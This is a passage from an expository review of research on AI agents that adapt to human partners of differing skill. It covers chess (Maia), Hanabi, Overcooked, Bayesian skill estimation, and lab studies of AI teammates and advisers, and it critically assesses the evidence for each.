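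Frequent handoffs matter in this kind of training. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps the coin flip at every word because, if handoffs came only at the end of a sentence, the strong model could keep control by never finishing one.

### When the agent adapts to the wrong partner

The chess agents' designers knew exactly who the partner would be, an advantage that a real teammate's designers would often lack. Hamade and colleagues removed this advantage by building another set of agents for Maia 1900, which imitates much better players, and then giving each set the other's partner. The table shows each team's share of the points against a team led by Leela.

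| Agent | Game | Built for Maia 1100, plays with Maia 1900 | Built for Maia 1900, plays with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Coin flip | 41.5% | 51% |
| Tree | Hand and brain | 52.5% | 57% |
| Look-ahead | Coin flip | 53% | 55% |
| Look-ahead | Hand and brain | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Self-play | Coin flip | 51.5% | 52% |
| Self-play | Hand and brain | 37.5% | 54% |

Agents built for the better player still beat Leela when they were paired with the worse one. But agents built for the worse player, when paired with the better one, did worse than Leela in three of the six cases, even though Leela makes no adjustment for its partner. The researchers suspect that these agents play bad moves to set traps, and that Maia 1900 doesn't fall for them. If so, underestimating people's skill may do less harm in work without opponents.

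It isn't enough either for the agent's model of its partner to match only the partner's rating. The researchers weakened the engine Stockfish until it played about as well as Maia 1100 but in a very different style. With this partner, the look-ahead agent built for Maia took only 44% of the points. It did better with 23 models that each imitated a particular human player rated between 1400 and 1900. Using the generic Maia closest to each player's rating, it had a median score of 53.3% and clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. For one player rated 1650, using a model of that individual instead raised the score from 57% to 68%.

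### Playing on from the AI's move

All these partners were engines. Maia imitates people's moves, but it doesn't get tired, lose trust in its partner or learn the partner's habits during a game. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version, says that the model can't yet replace skilled human coaches. Hamade and colleagues call experiments with human players the natural next step.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a simpler version of the idea with people. Their assistant makes a single move, and the human plays the rest of the game. It chooses the move a that maximises

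Q<sub>H</sub>(s, a)

which is the expected result from position s if a human of that rating makes the later moves. Stockfish evaluates moves on the assumption that perfect play will follow. To estimate Q<sub>H</sub>, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from games on Lichess.

In simulations from random positions, the adapted move raised the win rate of players rated 800 by just over two percentage points compared with Stockfish's move, and that of players rated 2400 by about 0.3 points. In simulated games where the assistant could step in repeatedly, adapted moves were better than Stockfish's for the 800-rated players even when the assistant made up to half of the team's moves. For the 2400-rated players, they were better only up to about 5%. Compatibility matters less when the AI makes more of the moves, because it can follow up its own.

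Detecting such small gains with people would take tens of thousands of games. The researchers therefore picked positions where the simulations predicted that the adapted move would beat Stockfish's by at least 20 percentage points. They recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game began just after an ordinary human move, Stockfish's move or the adapted move, and the player took over from there.

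Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the adapted move than after either of the others. The lowest-rated group did more than 35 percentage points better after the adapted move than after Stockfish's. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after these two moves, although the simulations had predicted a large difference.

This is good evidence that the best move for a perfect player can be a poor one to give a weaker human. However, the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary games, because the researchers chose the positions for their large predicted gains. The players also had to accept the move. And because their opponent was an engine imitating a player of similar strength, some of the gain may have come from positions that were harder for the opponent.

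In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club members rated between 400 and 2200 play whole games of hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. The players chose which role to take on each turn. They won 13 games, drew four and lost four against bots close to their own rating. But on scales from 0 to 6, they gave Maia an average of only 3 for trust and 2.4 for team cohesion.

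Some players thought Maia's bad moves were deliberate. One became convinced that it was playing worse on purpose as the game went on. Others started choosing the piece themselves to limit the damage Maia could do. Maia had learned from human games, but playing like a human evidently didn't make the purpose of its moves clear. The study didn't compare Maia with another AI partner, so it can't show whether an adapted agent would have earned more trust.

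### When partners can't see the same cards

Chess players can see the whole board, so if an AI makes a strange move, a good player can ignore the reasons for it and look for the best reply. In many teams, though, each member knows things the others don't, and a partner's actions are one of the few clues to what that partner knows.

The cooperative card game Hanabi isolates this problem. Players can see everyone's hand but their own. Together they try to build five coloured piles in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can tell a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number, but hints are limited, so a good one has to convey more than its literal content. If you point out my only red card, I may conclude that you want me to play it.

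Agents that train with copies of themselves can develop private codes for this. One such agent averaged 24 points with its own copy and about 21 with agents trained the same way, but only 9.2 with people. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method meant to prevent private codes. The resulting agent averaged 15.75 points with people, still far below the 24 it scored with itself.

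*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 over three with SmartBot.

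Experienced Hanabi players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This seems to reverse the chess result, where only the strongest players could do without an adapted partner. A likely reason is that an expert chess player can work out a good reply from the board alone, while an expert Hanabi player relies on knowing what a hint normally means. An agent that ignores those conventions makes some of that knowledge useless. The chess finding also concerns players' results, while the Hanabi finding concerns their opinions. Most of the Hanabi players considered themselves experienced, and only ten counted as novices.

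People can also like playing with learned agents. In a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with another method, off-belief learning. The simplest version of this method produces an agent that acts only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without inferring anything from its partner's choices. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it.

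The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated their partner, with a correlation of 0.2 excluding an agent that moved at random. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. In 43% of the AI's card plays that players flagged as questionable, the information available to the AI was already enough to show that the card would fail. These are correlations across a handful of agents, so they don't prove that removing such moves would raise the ratings.

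An AI partner's hints can affect what people do as well as how they feel about it. *The Convention Gap* (2026) analysed Hanabi games in which people played with one of three AI partners, drawn at random for each game. When people played a card in response to a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with one partner and about 8% of the time with each of the other two.

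## How can an agent find out how skilled its partner is, and adapt?

The designers of the chess agents knew in advance who the weaker partner would be, but an AI agent that joins an accounting department has to work out from the first few days' entries which colleagues can handle foreign currency.

Researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with a partner one has not trained with and whose abilities are unknown at the start. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge to their field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* in 2010. They imagine strangers helping a badly hurt cyclist without knowing who has a phone, who can run fast or who knows first aid. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, but should find another job if one of the others turns out to be a doctor.

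They also proposed comparing two agents as teammates by removing a random member from a team that can do the task and putting each agent in the empty place in turn. The better teammate is the agent whose teams score higher over many teams and tasks, regardless of what it can do alone.

### Teach the partner, or get on with the job?

A skilled agent sometimes has to choose between doing the most valuable thing itself and doing something that a weaker partner can learn from. Stone and colleagues describe a simple model of this choice in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three levers. The teacher knows each lever's average reward. The learner can't pull the best lever, and always pulls whichever of the other two has given the higher average reward so far. Both see the result of every pull.

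Suppose lever A, which only the teacher can reach, always pays 8. Lever B pays 2 or 10 with equal chance, so it averages 6. Lever C always pays 3. Someone has pulled B and C once each, and B paid 2. The learner now prefers C, and will never discover on its own that B is better on average.

If the teacher pulls B, it gives up 2 points on average. Half the time B yields 10 points, which raises B's observed average to 6 and makes the learner switch to B. The learner's next pull is then worth 4.5 points on average instead of 3.

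| Rounds left | Teacher always pulls A | Teacher pulls B once, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 |

The teacher should take the 8 points if only one round is left, but with two rounds left, the team can recover the points it gives up by teaching. An agent should therefore put more effort into teaching a new employee than into teaching a temp who leaves that afternoon.

The learner in this model doesn't know it has a partner, and the teacher can't talk to it, whereas an agent can tell a human colleague that B is better than it looks. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) also covers partners who act simultaneously, where the better-informed agent again tries to influence the other for the good of the team.

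The teacher also knows exactly how limited the learner is, whereas someone who joins a casual football game with strangers has to judge their ability within minutes. A good player will probably take the centre of the field among weaker players and look for a supporting role among stronger ones.

### Updating a belief about skill

Bayes' rule is a standard way to make such a judgement. Suppose an agent thinks a new accountant is equally likely to be an expert, who gets 90% of entries right, or a beginner, who gets 60% right. It watches her make three entries, and only the first is right.

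After each entry, the agent multiplies its belief in each possibility by the chance that such a person would have produced that result, and rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 100%. After the first entry, for example, its belief that she is an expert is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

The agent can leave the next entry to its partner or do it itself. A right entry is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1, so leaving it to an expert is worth 0.8 on average and leaving it to a beginner is worth 0.2. In this example, the agent always gets entries right, but doing one is worth only 0.3 because other work has to wait.

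| After | Belief that she is an expert | Value of leaving the next entry to her | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entries | 50% | 0.50 | Leave it to her |
| Right | 60% | 0.56 | Leave it to her |
| Right, wrong | 27% | 0.36 | Leave it to her |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 9% | 0.25 | Do it itself |

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on assumptions that are harder to meet. The agent had to know how often experts and beginners make mistakes, and it had to recognise a mistake when it saw one, which an agent less skilled than its partner often can't do. It also assumed that the accountant was equally good at every kind of entry and that her skill stayed the same while it watched. The methods below differ mainly in how they get around these assumptions.

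### A kitchen for two

Researchers have tested many of these methods in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version with five kitchens that cause different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, each cook can reach only part of the kitchen, so neither can serve a soup alone.

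Self-play agents, which train with copies of themselves, can beat human experts at competitive games but cooperate badly with people in games like Hanabi. One explanation is that such an agent expects everyone to play perfectly. That assumption is safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent slips. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for a joint result worth 8, but its partner doesn't do their part and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

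In the kitchen, self-play agents did very well with their own copies and much worse with a model trained to imitate human players. Agents that had practised with a similar model did better. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

### Practising with stand-ins for beginners

Recording enough human games to imitate is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided this expense with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that each developed its own habits, and saved a copy of each before it had learned anything, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. The early copies stand in for beginners. The team then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 copies, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

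Leaving out the early copies made the agent much worse. The table shows the average number of soups that a team delivered per game.

| Test partner | Trained with early copies | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with different partners. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with an ordinary self-play agent, an agent that had trained in a group, or one that had trained with a model of human play. They also preferred it to all three. The early copies made a significant difference with human partners too.

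Simulated beginners may not make the same mistakes as human beginners. An untrained network presses buttons more or less at random, while a human beginner knows that soup goes in a dish but may forget which key picks up the dish. The look-ahead chess agent had a similar problem when a weakened Stockfish replaced Maia.

The results with people show that crude stand-ins for human partners can still be useful. One reason may be that human players stand still much of the time, which an agent seldom sees if it trains only with agents like itself. The Fictitious Co-Play agent kept moving more than the other agents did in most kitchens. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. But the results are averages over all players, so they don't show whether the weakest players gained the most.

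*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to make the stand-ins more realistic by training a model on the games of simulated agents and then adjusting it with a small amount of human play. The model can generate many new practice partners, including ones that behave more like people.

### Recognising a strategy during the game

A Fictitious Co-Play agent can remember and react to what its partner has done, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the partner that a designer could read. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that does produce one.

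The agent's designers first record games between many simulated agents. A neural network compresses each stretch of play into a short list of numbers from which it can predict the player's next actions. An algorithm sorts these lists into groups, each representing a strategy. The designers then train the agent with simulated partners from one group at a time and tell it which group it is facing, so it learns a suitable response to each.

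During a real game, nobody tells the agent which strategy its partner is using. Each group predicts the partner's next action, and the agent shifts its belief towards the groups that predicted well. This is much like the Bayesian update above, with one addition called fixed share. After every update, the agent takes a small part of its total belief and divides it equally among all the groups:

new belief = (1 − α) × updated belief + α / K

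where K is the number of groups and α is the share it redistributes.

This addition matters when a partner's skill changes. Suppose our accountant gets ten entries in a row wrong while learning new software, and then gets everything right. With plain Bayesian updating, an agent that started at 50% needs 35 correct entries before it rates her as more likely an expert than a beginner, compared with seven when α is 5%.

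The designers tested this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a game. A version without fixed share did not detect the change and scored lower in the second half. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, and good predictions don't always lead to a higher score.

They compared TALENTS with an agent based on the generated partners described above, known as GAMMA, and with one that had learned a single way of playing with everyone. The kitchens in these tests had two recipes and time limits on orders. These are the average scores with 12 new simulated partners, when all three agents had trained on a population with varied preferences:

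| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | One policy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In an online experiment, 119 people played a four-minute round with each agent. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other two agents. People also rated TALENTS higher than the single-policy agent, but not the third agent, for trust and for how smoothly the team worked.

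The failure in Forced Coordination shows how training with weak partners can go wrong. Neither cook can serve a soup alone there, so when the agent practises with a partner who can't do their part, the team earns almost nothing and the agent learns little. The training method made this worse by more often picking partners with whom the team did badly. Practising with weak partners seems to help most when the agent can get something done despite them.

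### Switching between routines

An agent can also adapt by choosing from a set of routines without first identifying its partner. In the agent described by Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, a "manager" watches the game over time and picks one of five or six routines, and a "controller" carries it out step by step. Another component decides when to stop and let the manager choose again. (The paper calls the routines "skills", but they are the agent's own habits and have nothing to do with how skilled the partner is.)

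If the team's score is the only reward, all the routines tend to turn into the same one. The controller therefore gets an extra reward for keeping them distinct. In a situation s, the reward for routine z is

KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )

which measures how far the probabilities of the agent's actions under that routine differ from their average over all routines. If two equally common routines both fetch an onion half the time and a dish half the time, the reward is zero. If one always fetches an onion and the other always fetches a dish, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Nothing in this formula refers to the partner's skill. The manager has to learn which routine suits which partner from the team's score.

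The same three researchers published a second method that month in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The method's extra reward is higher when a routine looks similar across partners and different from the other routines.

Both methods' agents trained with 16 simulated partners, saved at early, middle and late stages of training as in Fictitious Co-Play, and were then tested with new partners made the same way. When the partner was a model that imitates people, the first method's agent scored 14% to 55% more than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, depending on the kitchen. With the new simulated partners, scores varied strangely little between the three stages. For the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Cramped Room, the standard deviation was 1 point around an average of 138, as if a beginner was almost as good a partner as an expert.

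Both papers report that people scored 22% to 47% more with the new method than with HiPT, an earlier agent that also has a manager and a controller. This appears to be one experiment. The first paper counts 24 participants and the second counts 19, but their average scores are identical apart from rounding, for HiPT and for the new method, in all five kitchens:

| Kitchen | People with HiPT | People with the new method | Gain |
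|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

The two methods scored differently with simulated partners, so it is unclear which one the people played with. The averages also imply gains of 30% to 75%, which doesn't match the range in either paper. The 75% gain in Forced Coordination amounts to less than one extra soup, so the percentage can make a small improvement look large.

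HiPT was the only comparison, which also made the test easier. Participants never played with Fictitious Co-Play, which had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens when the partner was a model imitating people. Until someone repeats the experiment, it offers weak evidence that switching routines helps real partners, and no evidence about whether it helps beginners in particular.

### Unskilled, or just different?

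A player's low score may reflect a preference rather than a lack of skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a player who dislikes onions makes tomato soup even though it takes many extra moves. A Fictitious Co-Play agent that has only seen onion soup spoils this player's plan. The paper suggests training agents with partners who have various preferences, including ones that lower the score.

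People also differ in habits that are neither better nor worse. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked at moments in human games where the right move depends on which convention the players are following. The convention that an agent learns in self-play worked well in only half of these moments. The Bayesian agent above would make the same kind of error with an accountant who books shipping costs to a different account than it expects, and after a few such entries it would mistake her for a beginner.

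In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate what a partner can't do from what the partner chooses not to do. If a person leaves a heavy box for a household robot to carry, they may be unable to lift it, or they may have planned to do something else. The robot should plan differently in the two cases.

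The method describes a partner by a list of abilities, such as chopping vegetables or delivering dishes, each marked as present or absent. After each task, the agent generates 500 possible lists. For each one, it works out how the two would have done the task together if the partner had exactly those abilities, and it keeps the lists whose predicted result resembles what happened. If 36 of the 40 lists it keeps mark delivering dishes as absent, the agent concludes that the partner probably can't deliver them. The agent doesn't need to practise with a population of partners, and it can use what it has learned about a person in their next task together, even if that task is different.

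After five tasks in a simulated household, the agent had correctly identified almost all of the simulated human's abilities from a list of 20. The share of the agent's choices that the human had to correct fell from about 75% at the start to below 5% for a human with few abilities and below 30% for one with many.

In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the agent misjudged about two of them after five tasks with simulated partners. It assigned fewer impossible jobs, but the number of corrections hardly changed for two of the three types of partner. There are many good ways to make a salad, and knowing what a partner can do doesn't reveal which way they will choose.

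Fifteen people then played 15 games each, with a list of actions they weren't allowed to use. The original method often learned nothing from their games because the players rarely followed the single plan it had simulated. A second version compares each game with up to 50 different plans, and keeps a list of abilities if any of those plans is close to what the player did. The table shows the share of abilities that each version got wrong.

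| The player could not | Original version | Version with many plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Chop or deliver | 75% | 39% |
| Handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

The improvement is large, but so is the remaining error. A player who can't handle any of the three vegetables lacks three of the ten abilities, and so does a player who can't use either plate or deliver. An agent that assumed either player could do everything would be wrong about 30% of the list, hardly more than the better version's 29%. So the method has not yet been shown to be more useful with real people than assuming they can do everything. Tisnikar and colleagues also analysed the games afterwards, so no agent adapted its play to these estimates while working with a person.

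A list of abilities is also a coarse description of skill. It can show that someone never chops vegetables, but not that they chop slowly or make a mistake one time in five.

### When both partners make mistakes

In most of these experiments the agent knows the task well, but *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies a team in which neither the person nor the robot does. The person steers the robot across a frozen lake, drawn as an eight-by-eight grid, and tries to avoid holes and slippery squares. Both sometimes mistake a safe square for a slippery one or the reverse, and fog hides parts of the lake from the person. The robot can carry out the person's command, refuse it, or make a different move, and it can explain why.

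The robot doesn't estimate how skilled the person is. It estimates how likely they are to go along with its interventions. In the simplest version of such an estimate, the robot starts with no opinion and uses

(times accepted + 1) / (times intervened + 2)

so a person who has accepted one intervention out of three has an estimated 40% chance of accepting the next. Before each move, the robot simulates possible continuations of the game with its current estimate, and picks the action that leads to the best results.

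A robot helper needs to consider both its partner's skill and how readily the partner follows its warnings. A beginner who ignores every warning gets little from a robot that only gives warnings, while a beginner who obeys every warning will also obey the mistaken ones. This method can distinguish these two beginners, but it can't distinguish a stubborn beginner from an expert who has good reason to ignore the robot.

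In a first experiment, with data from 29 people, teams scored best when the robot took control, but people liked that style least. Most preferred a robot that stopped them and explained why, although the explanations didn't improve their scores. In a second experiment, with data from 25 people, the adaptive robot did significantly better than one that intervened by a fixed rule, and 68% of participants ranked it first. The second experiment also compared the adaptive robot with one designed to make the team lose, but that comparison mainly confirms that the adaptive method can influence the outcome.

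The researchers varied user skill only in simulations, by changing how well the simulated user could solve the task. The adaptive robot's advantage was clearest with the least expert simulated users. The human experiments didn't compare beginners with experts, so whether this holds for people is untested.

### When the partner is adapting too

People learn while they work, including how to work with the agent. When the person and the agent both change in response to each other, researchers call it mutual adaptation or co-learning. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. More than half of the 77 publications it lists were only two or three years old at the time of the review, and several of the experiments had ten participants or fewer.

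Most of the methods above train the agent for a partner who stays the same. Fictitious Co-Play uses partners that can no longer learn, and the agents with routines meet one unchanging partner per game. TALENTS allows for change, but its designers tested this by swapping one simulated partner for another, which is more abrupt than a person gradually improving. Natarajan and colleagues let the person's willingness to comply change, but assumed constant skill in their simulations.

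Short experiments make this assumption look safer than it is. Participants spent a minute at a time with each partner in the Fictitious Co-Play study and four minutes in the TALENTS study. In the frozen lake study, participants played two rounds with each robot, with no statistically significant improvement in the second. A colleague may work with the same agent for months. If their joint results improve, it will be hard to tell whether the agent adapted, the person learned, or both, unless other people work for just as long with an agent that never adapts.

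An agent's adaptation can also stop it from noticing that a person has improved. In the accounting example, the agent took over after three entries because it was 91% sure that its partner was a beginner. From then on it sees none of her work, so with plain Bayesian updating its belief stays at 91% even if she takes a course and becomes an expert. Fixed share happens to help. If the agent keeps redistributing 5% of its belief after every entry it makes itself, its confidence slowly fades, and after five entries it lets her try again. The agent accepts a slightly worse expected result for that test, as the teacher did when pulling lever B, but here the agent is the one learning.

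## Do weaker and stronger human teams need different things from an AI?

Designers have tested most adaptive agents with simulated beginners and experts. A few laboratory experiments have instead measured the skill of human teams and then given them an AI member or adviser. In one, an AI that outplayed most people made the weaker teams perform worse. In another, AIs that only gave advice seemed to help the weakest teams most.

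### A better player in a worse team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) put people in small teams, or "laboratory firms", to play a cooperative Nintendo Switch game. According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, the researchers first tested each participant's skill on a set of video games. The teams then had one minute at a time to collect the ingredients for a recipe. The game's built-in AI player outperforms the vast majority of people, so replacing a person with it should have made the team stronger.

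*Super Mario Meets AI* randomised which firms received an automated player and also randomised the arrival of new human players. The human arrivals are a useful comparison because any newcomer can disrupt a team.

Teams did worse with the AI. The remaining people each produced less, bumped into one another more often and were worse at anticipating one another's movements. Some simple arithmetic shows how large such a disruption has to be. Suppose three people collect six ingredients each, 18 in all, and an AI that collects nine replaces one of them. The team should now collect 21. It does worse than before only if the two remaining people fall below 4.5 each, which is a loss of a quarter. (The loss can be smaller if they also get in the AI's way.)

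A weaker team has more to gain from the same AI. If each member collects only four, and the AI replaces one of them, the two who remain would each have to fall below 1.5 before the team did worse. Yet Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that performance fell most in low- and medium-skilled teams, while the AI did not hurt highly skilled ones. The weaker teams must have coordinated much worse with the AI, because their performance fell even though they had the most to gain from its ability.

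The researchers explain the difference by suggesting that highly skilled teams had routines that an automated co-worker could fit into. Trust and effort also fell when the AI joined, but people of all skill levels disliked playing with it, even when it earned them a higher bonus, so dislike alone is unlikely to explain why the weaker teams suffered more.

There are other possible explanations. Good players may need less attention for their own moves and so have more for watching the AI, or they may have more experience with computer-controlled characters. The researchers can't rule these out because they measured skill rather than assigning it. Kogut suggests that firms may find it easier to bring in AI workers if they write down protocols for working with them. If routines protected the skilled teams, giving a weak team a simple one, such as "you take the left side", should protect it too.

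The losses were also largest in the short term, so the teams seem to have partly adjusted to the AI. But the AI was a stock character from a console game, and an agent designed for teamwork might cause less trouble from the start.

### Advisers that do none of the work

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied 113 teams of three in a search and rescue mission simulated in the video game Minecraft. Each team had 17 minutes to find victims in a partly collapsed building, stabilise them and carry them to the right exit for their injuries.

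Only the medic could identify and treat injuries, but they needed a teammate nearby to stabilise a critical victim. The engineer cleared rubble and knew which rooms might collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room. Players talked to one another and could place marker blocks to show everyone where they had found a victim or needed help.

Before the missions, the researchers measured each person's potential for taskwork and teamwork:

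| Taskwork potential | Teamwork potential |
|---|---|
| Sense of direction | Reading emotions from photographs of eyes |
| Experience with video games | Confidence in social situations |
| A timed test of actions in the game | Attitude to working in groups |

A person counted as high on a kind of potential if they scored above the median on at least two of the three measures in its column. Each team's profile was the one that the majority of its members had.

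Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had one of six AI advisers built by different research groups. The AI advisers were meant to help the players work together. They could see what each player saw and did, but they did not have the victims' locations and could not do any of the rescue work.

The main comparison was between teams low on both kinds of potential and teams high on both, using scores from only the second of their two missions. Averaged over all these teams, the type of adviser made no significant difference to the mission score. But its effect depended on the team's potential, and this interaction accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores. AI advisers helped the low-potential teams about as much as human advisers did. High-potential teams did best with a human adviser, and Bendell and colleagues note that the AI advisers may have lowered these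 teams' scores.

Weak and strong teams might need different advice because they used marker blocks differently. Without an adviser, the weak teams failed to use the markers effectively, while the strong teams tended to use too many. A good adviser might therefore prompt a weak team to share more and a strong team to share less. Teams with an adviser lost less time to members getting trapped in collapsing rooms, and this benefit did not clearly depend on the team's profile.

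The evidence for these differences is limited, even though the study had 113 teams. Only 97 teams had enough data for a profile. Of those 97, 54 were at one of the two extremes, and only about 13 of the 97 had no adviser. If weak teams were as common among those 13 as among the rest, only three or four weak teams had no adviser. The study also pooled six quite different AI advisers, so it can't show which of their features helped.

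All six advisers had access to their teams' profiles. The researchers did not test the same advisers without the profiles, so the result doesn't show that an adviser has to know a team's skill level to help it.

### Who likes the adviser?

The people who benefit most from an AI adviser may not rate it highly. In the rescue experiment, participants with low taskwork and low teamwork potential rated their adviser the least reasonable, although teams with that profile gained the most from having one. Participants with low taskwork but high teamwork potential rated it the most reasonable, as did teams with that profile, but those teams had the lowest mission scores across all types of adviser. Ratings of the adviser's dependability showed no clear pattern.

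Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, looked more closely at such perceptions in another Minecraft simulation. Teams of three disposed of bombs while an AI adviser sent them text messages, to which they could reply only by choosing from a list. Teams with more potential thought better of their own teamwork, partly because they performed better.

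Teams' opinions of the adviser did not depend significantly on how well they performed. Teams with more taskwork and teamwork potential rated it higher, whereas the earlier result linked low taskwork potential to the highest ratings. In Hanabi, too, the team's score only weakly predicted what people thought of their AI partner. Designers who rely on satisfaction surveys could easily remove an adviser from the teams it helps most.

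### A synthetic pilot among novices

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the experiment with simulated drone crews that Lyons and colleagues described. The experiment varied the pilot's skill, while the other two crew members were always novices. Ten crews had a synthetic pilot, ten had a novice human and ten had an expert. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes to photograph a series of targets.

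| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The difference in mission score between crews with a synthetic pilot and crews with a novice pilot was not statistically significant. The synthetic pilot itself scored significantly lower than the novices, and its crews took longer to get a good photograph at each target.

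The same synthetic pilot had scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple software agents as its crewmates, above even the expert's average in the table, but it scored 608 with people. Some of this drop may have had little to do with teamwork in general. The pilot had trouble with ordinary language, so its human crewmates had to write to it using a template. In four missions, it stopped responding altogether, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Its results also varied about three times as much as the novices' did. Still, a test with software partners would have been a very poor guide to its performance with people.

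The expert pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Only crews with the expert improved their mission scores from the first mission to the fourth. Crews with the synthetic pilot got worse over the five missions. A skilled communicator may therefore help novices learn as well as perform, but the expert also flew the drone better than the novices did, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two skills.

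### Telling people before they ask

Good crews in this simulator share information in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. A pilot who anticipates the photographer's needs sends the current altitude before being asked.

Sending information before a teammate asks for it saves time. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews in the same simulator, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text message. A question and its answer therefore took about 21 seconds, not counting typing time. An unrequested update takes half as long, and if the pilot sends it early enough, the photographer doesn't have to wait at all. Crews with shorter delays also scored higher.

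In their review of research on human teams, Lyons and colleagues report that high-performing teams ask fewer questions but still get all the information they need. Similarly, the all-human crews in the simulator gave more updates and asked fewer questions as they gained experience.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with a synthetic pilot requested information more than they volunteered it. Their counts suggest a slightly different pattern, in which these crews volunteered and requested less information than the other crews but repeated their requests more often.

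| Questions about others' status | First mission | Fifth mission |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pilot | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Novice pilot | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Expert pilot | 17.9 | 12.7 |

The crews with an expert had the best results and asked the most questions, partly because the expert's script included questions. Teammates may ask few questions because they anticipate one another's needs or because they barely communicate. To tell which, a designer also has to count the updates and check whether the information arrived in time.

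The crews might also have communicated less because they knew that their pilot was a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested a related possibility in another experiment, in which all the pilots were human but half of the 20 crews were told that theirs was synthetic. The average scores were almost identical, at 256 for these crews and 259 for the others. The crews told that their pilot was synthetic liked the pilot more. However, when asked later, 90% of their members said they had suspected that the pilot was human, so the deception may not have worked well.

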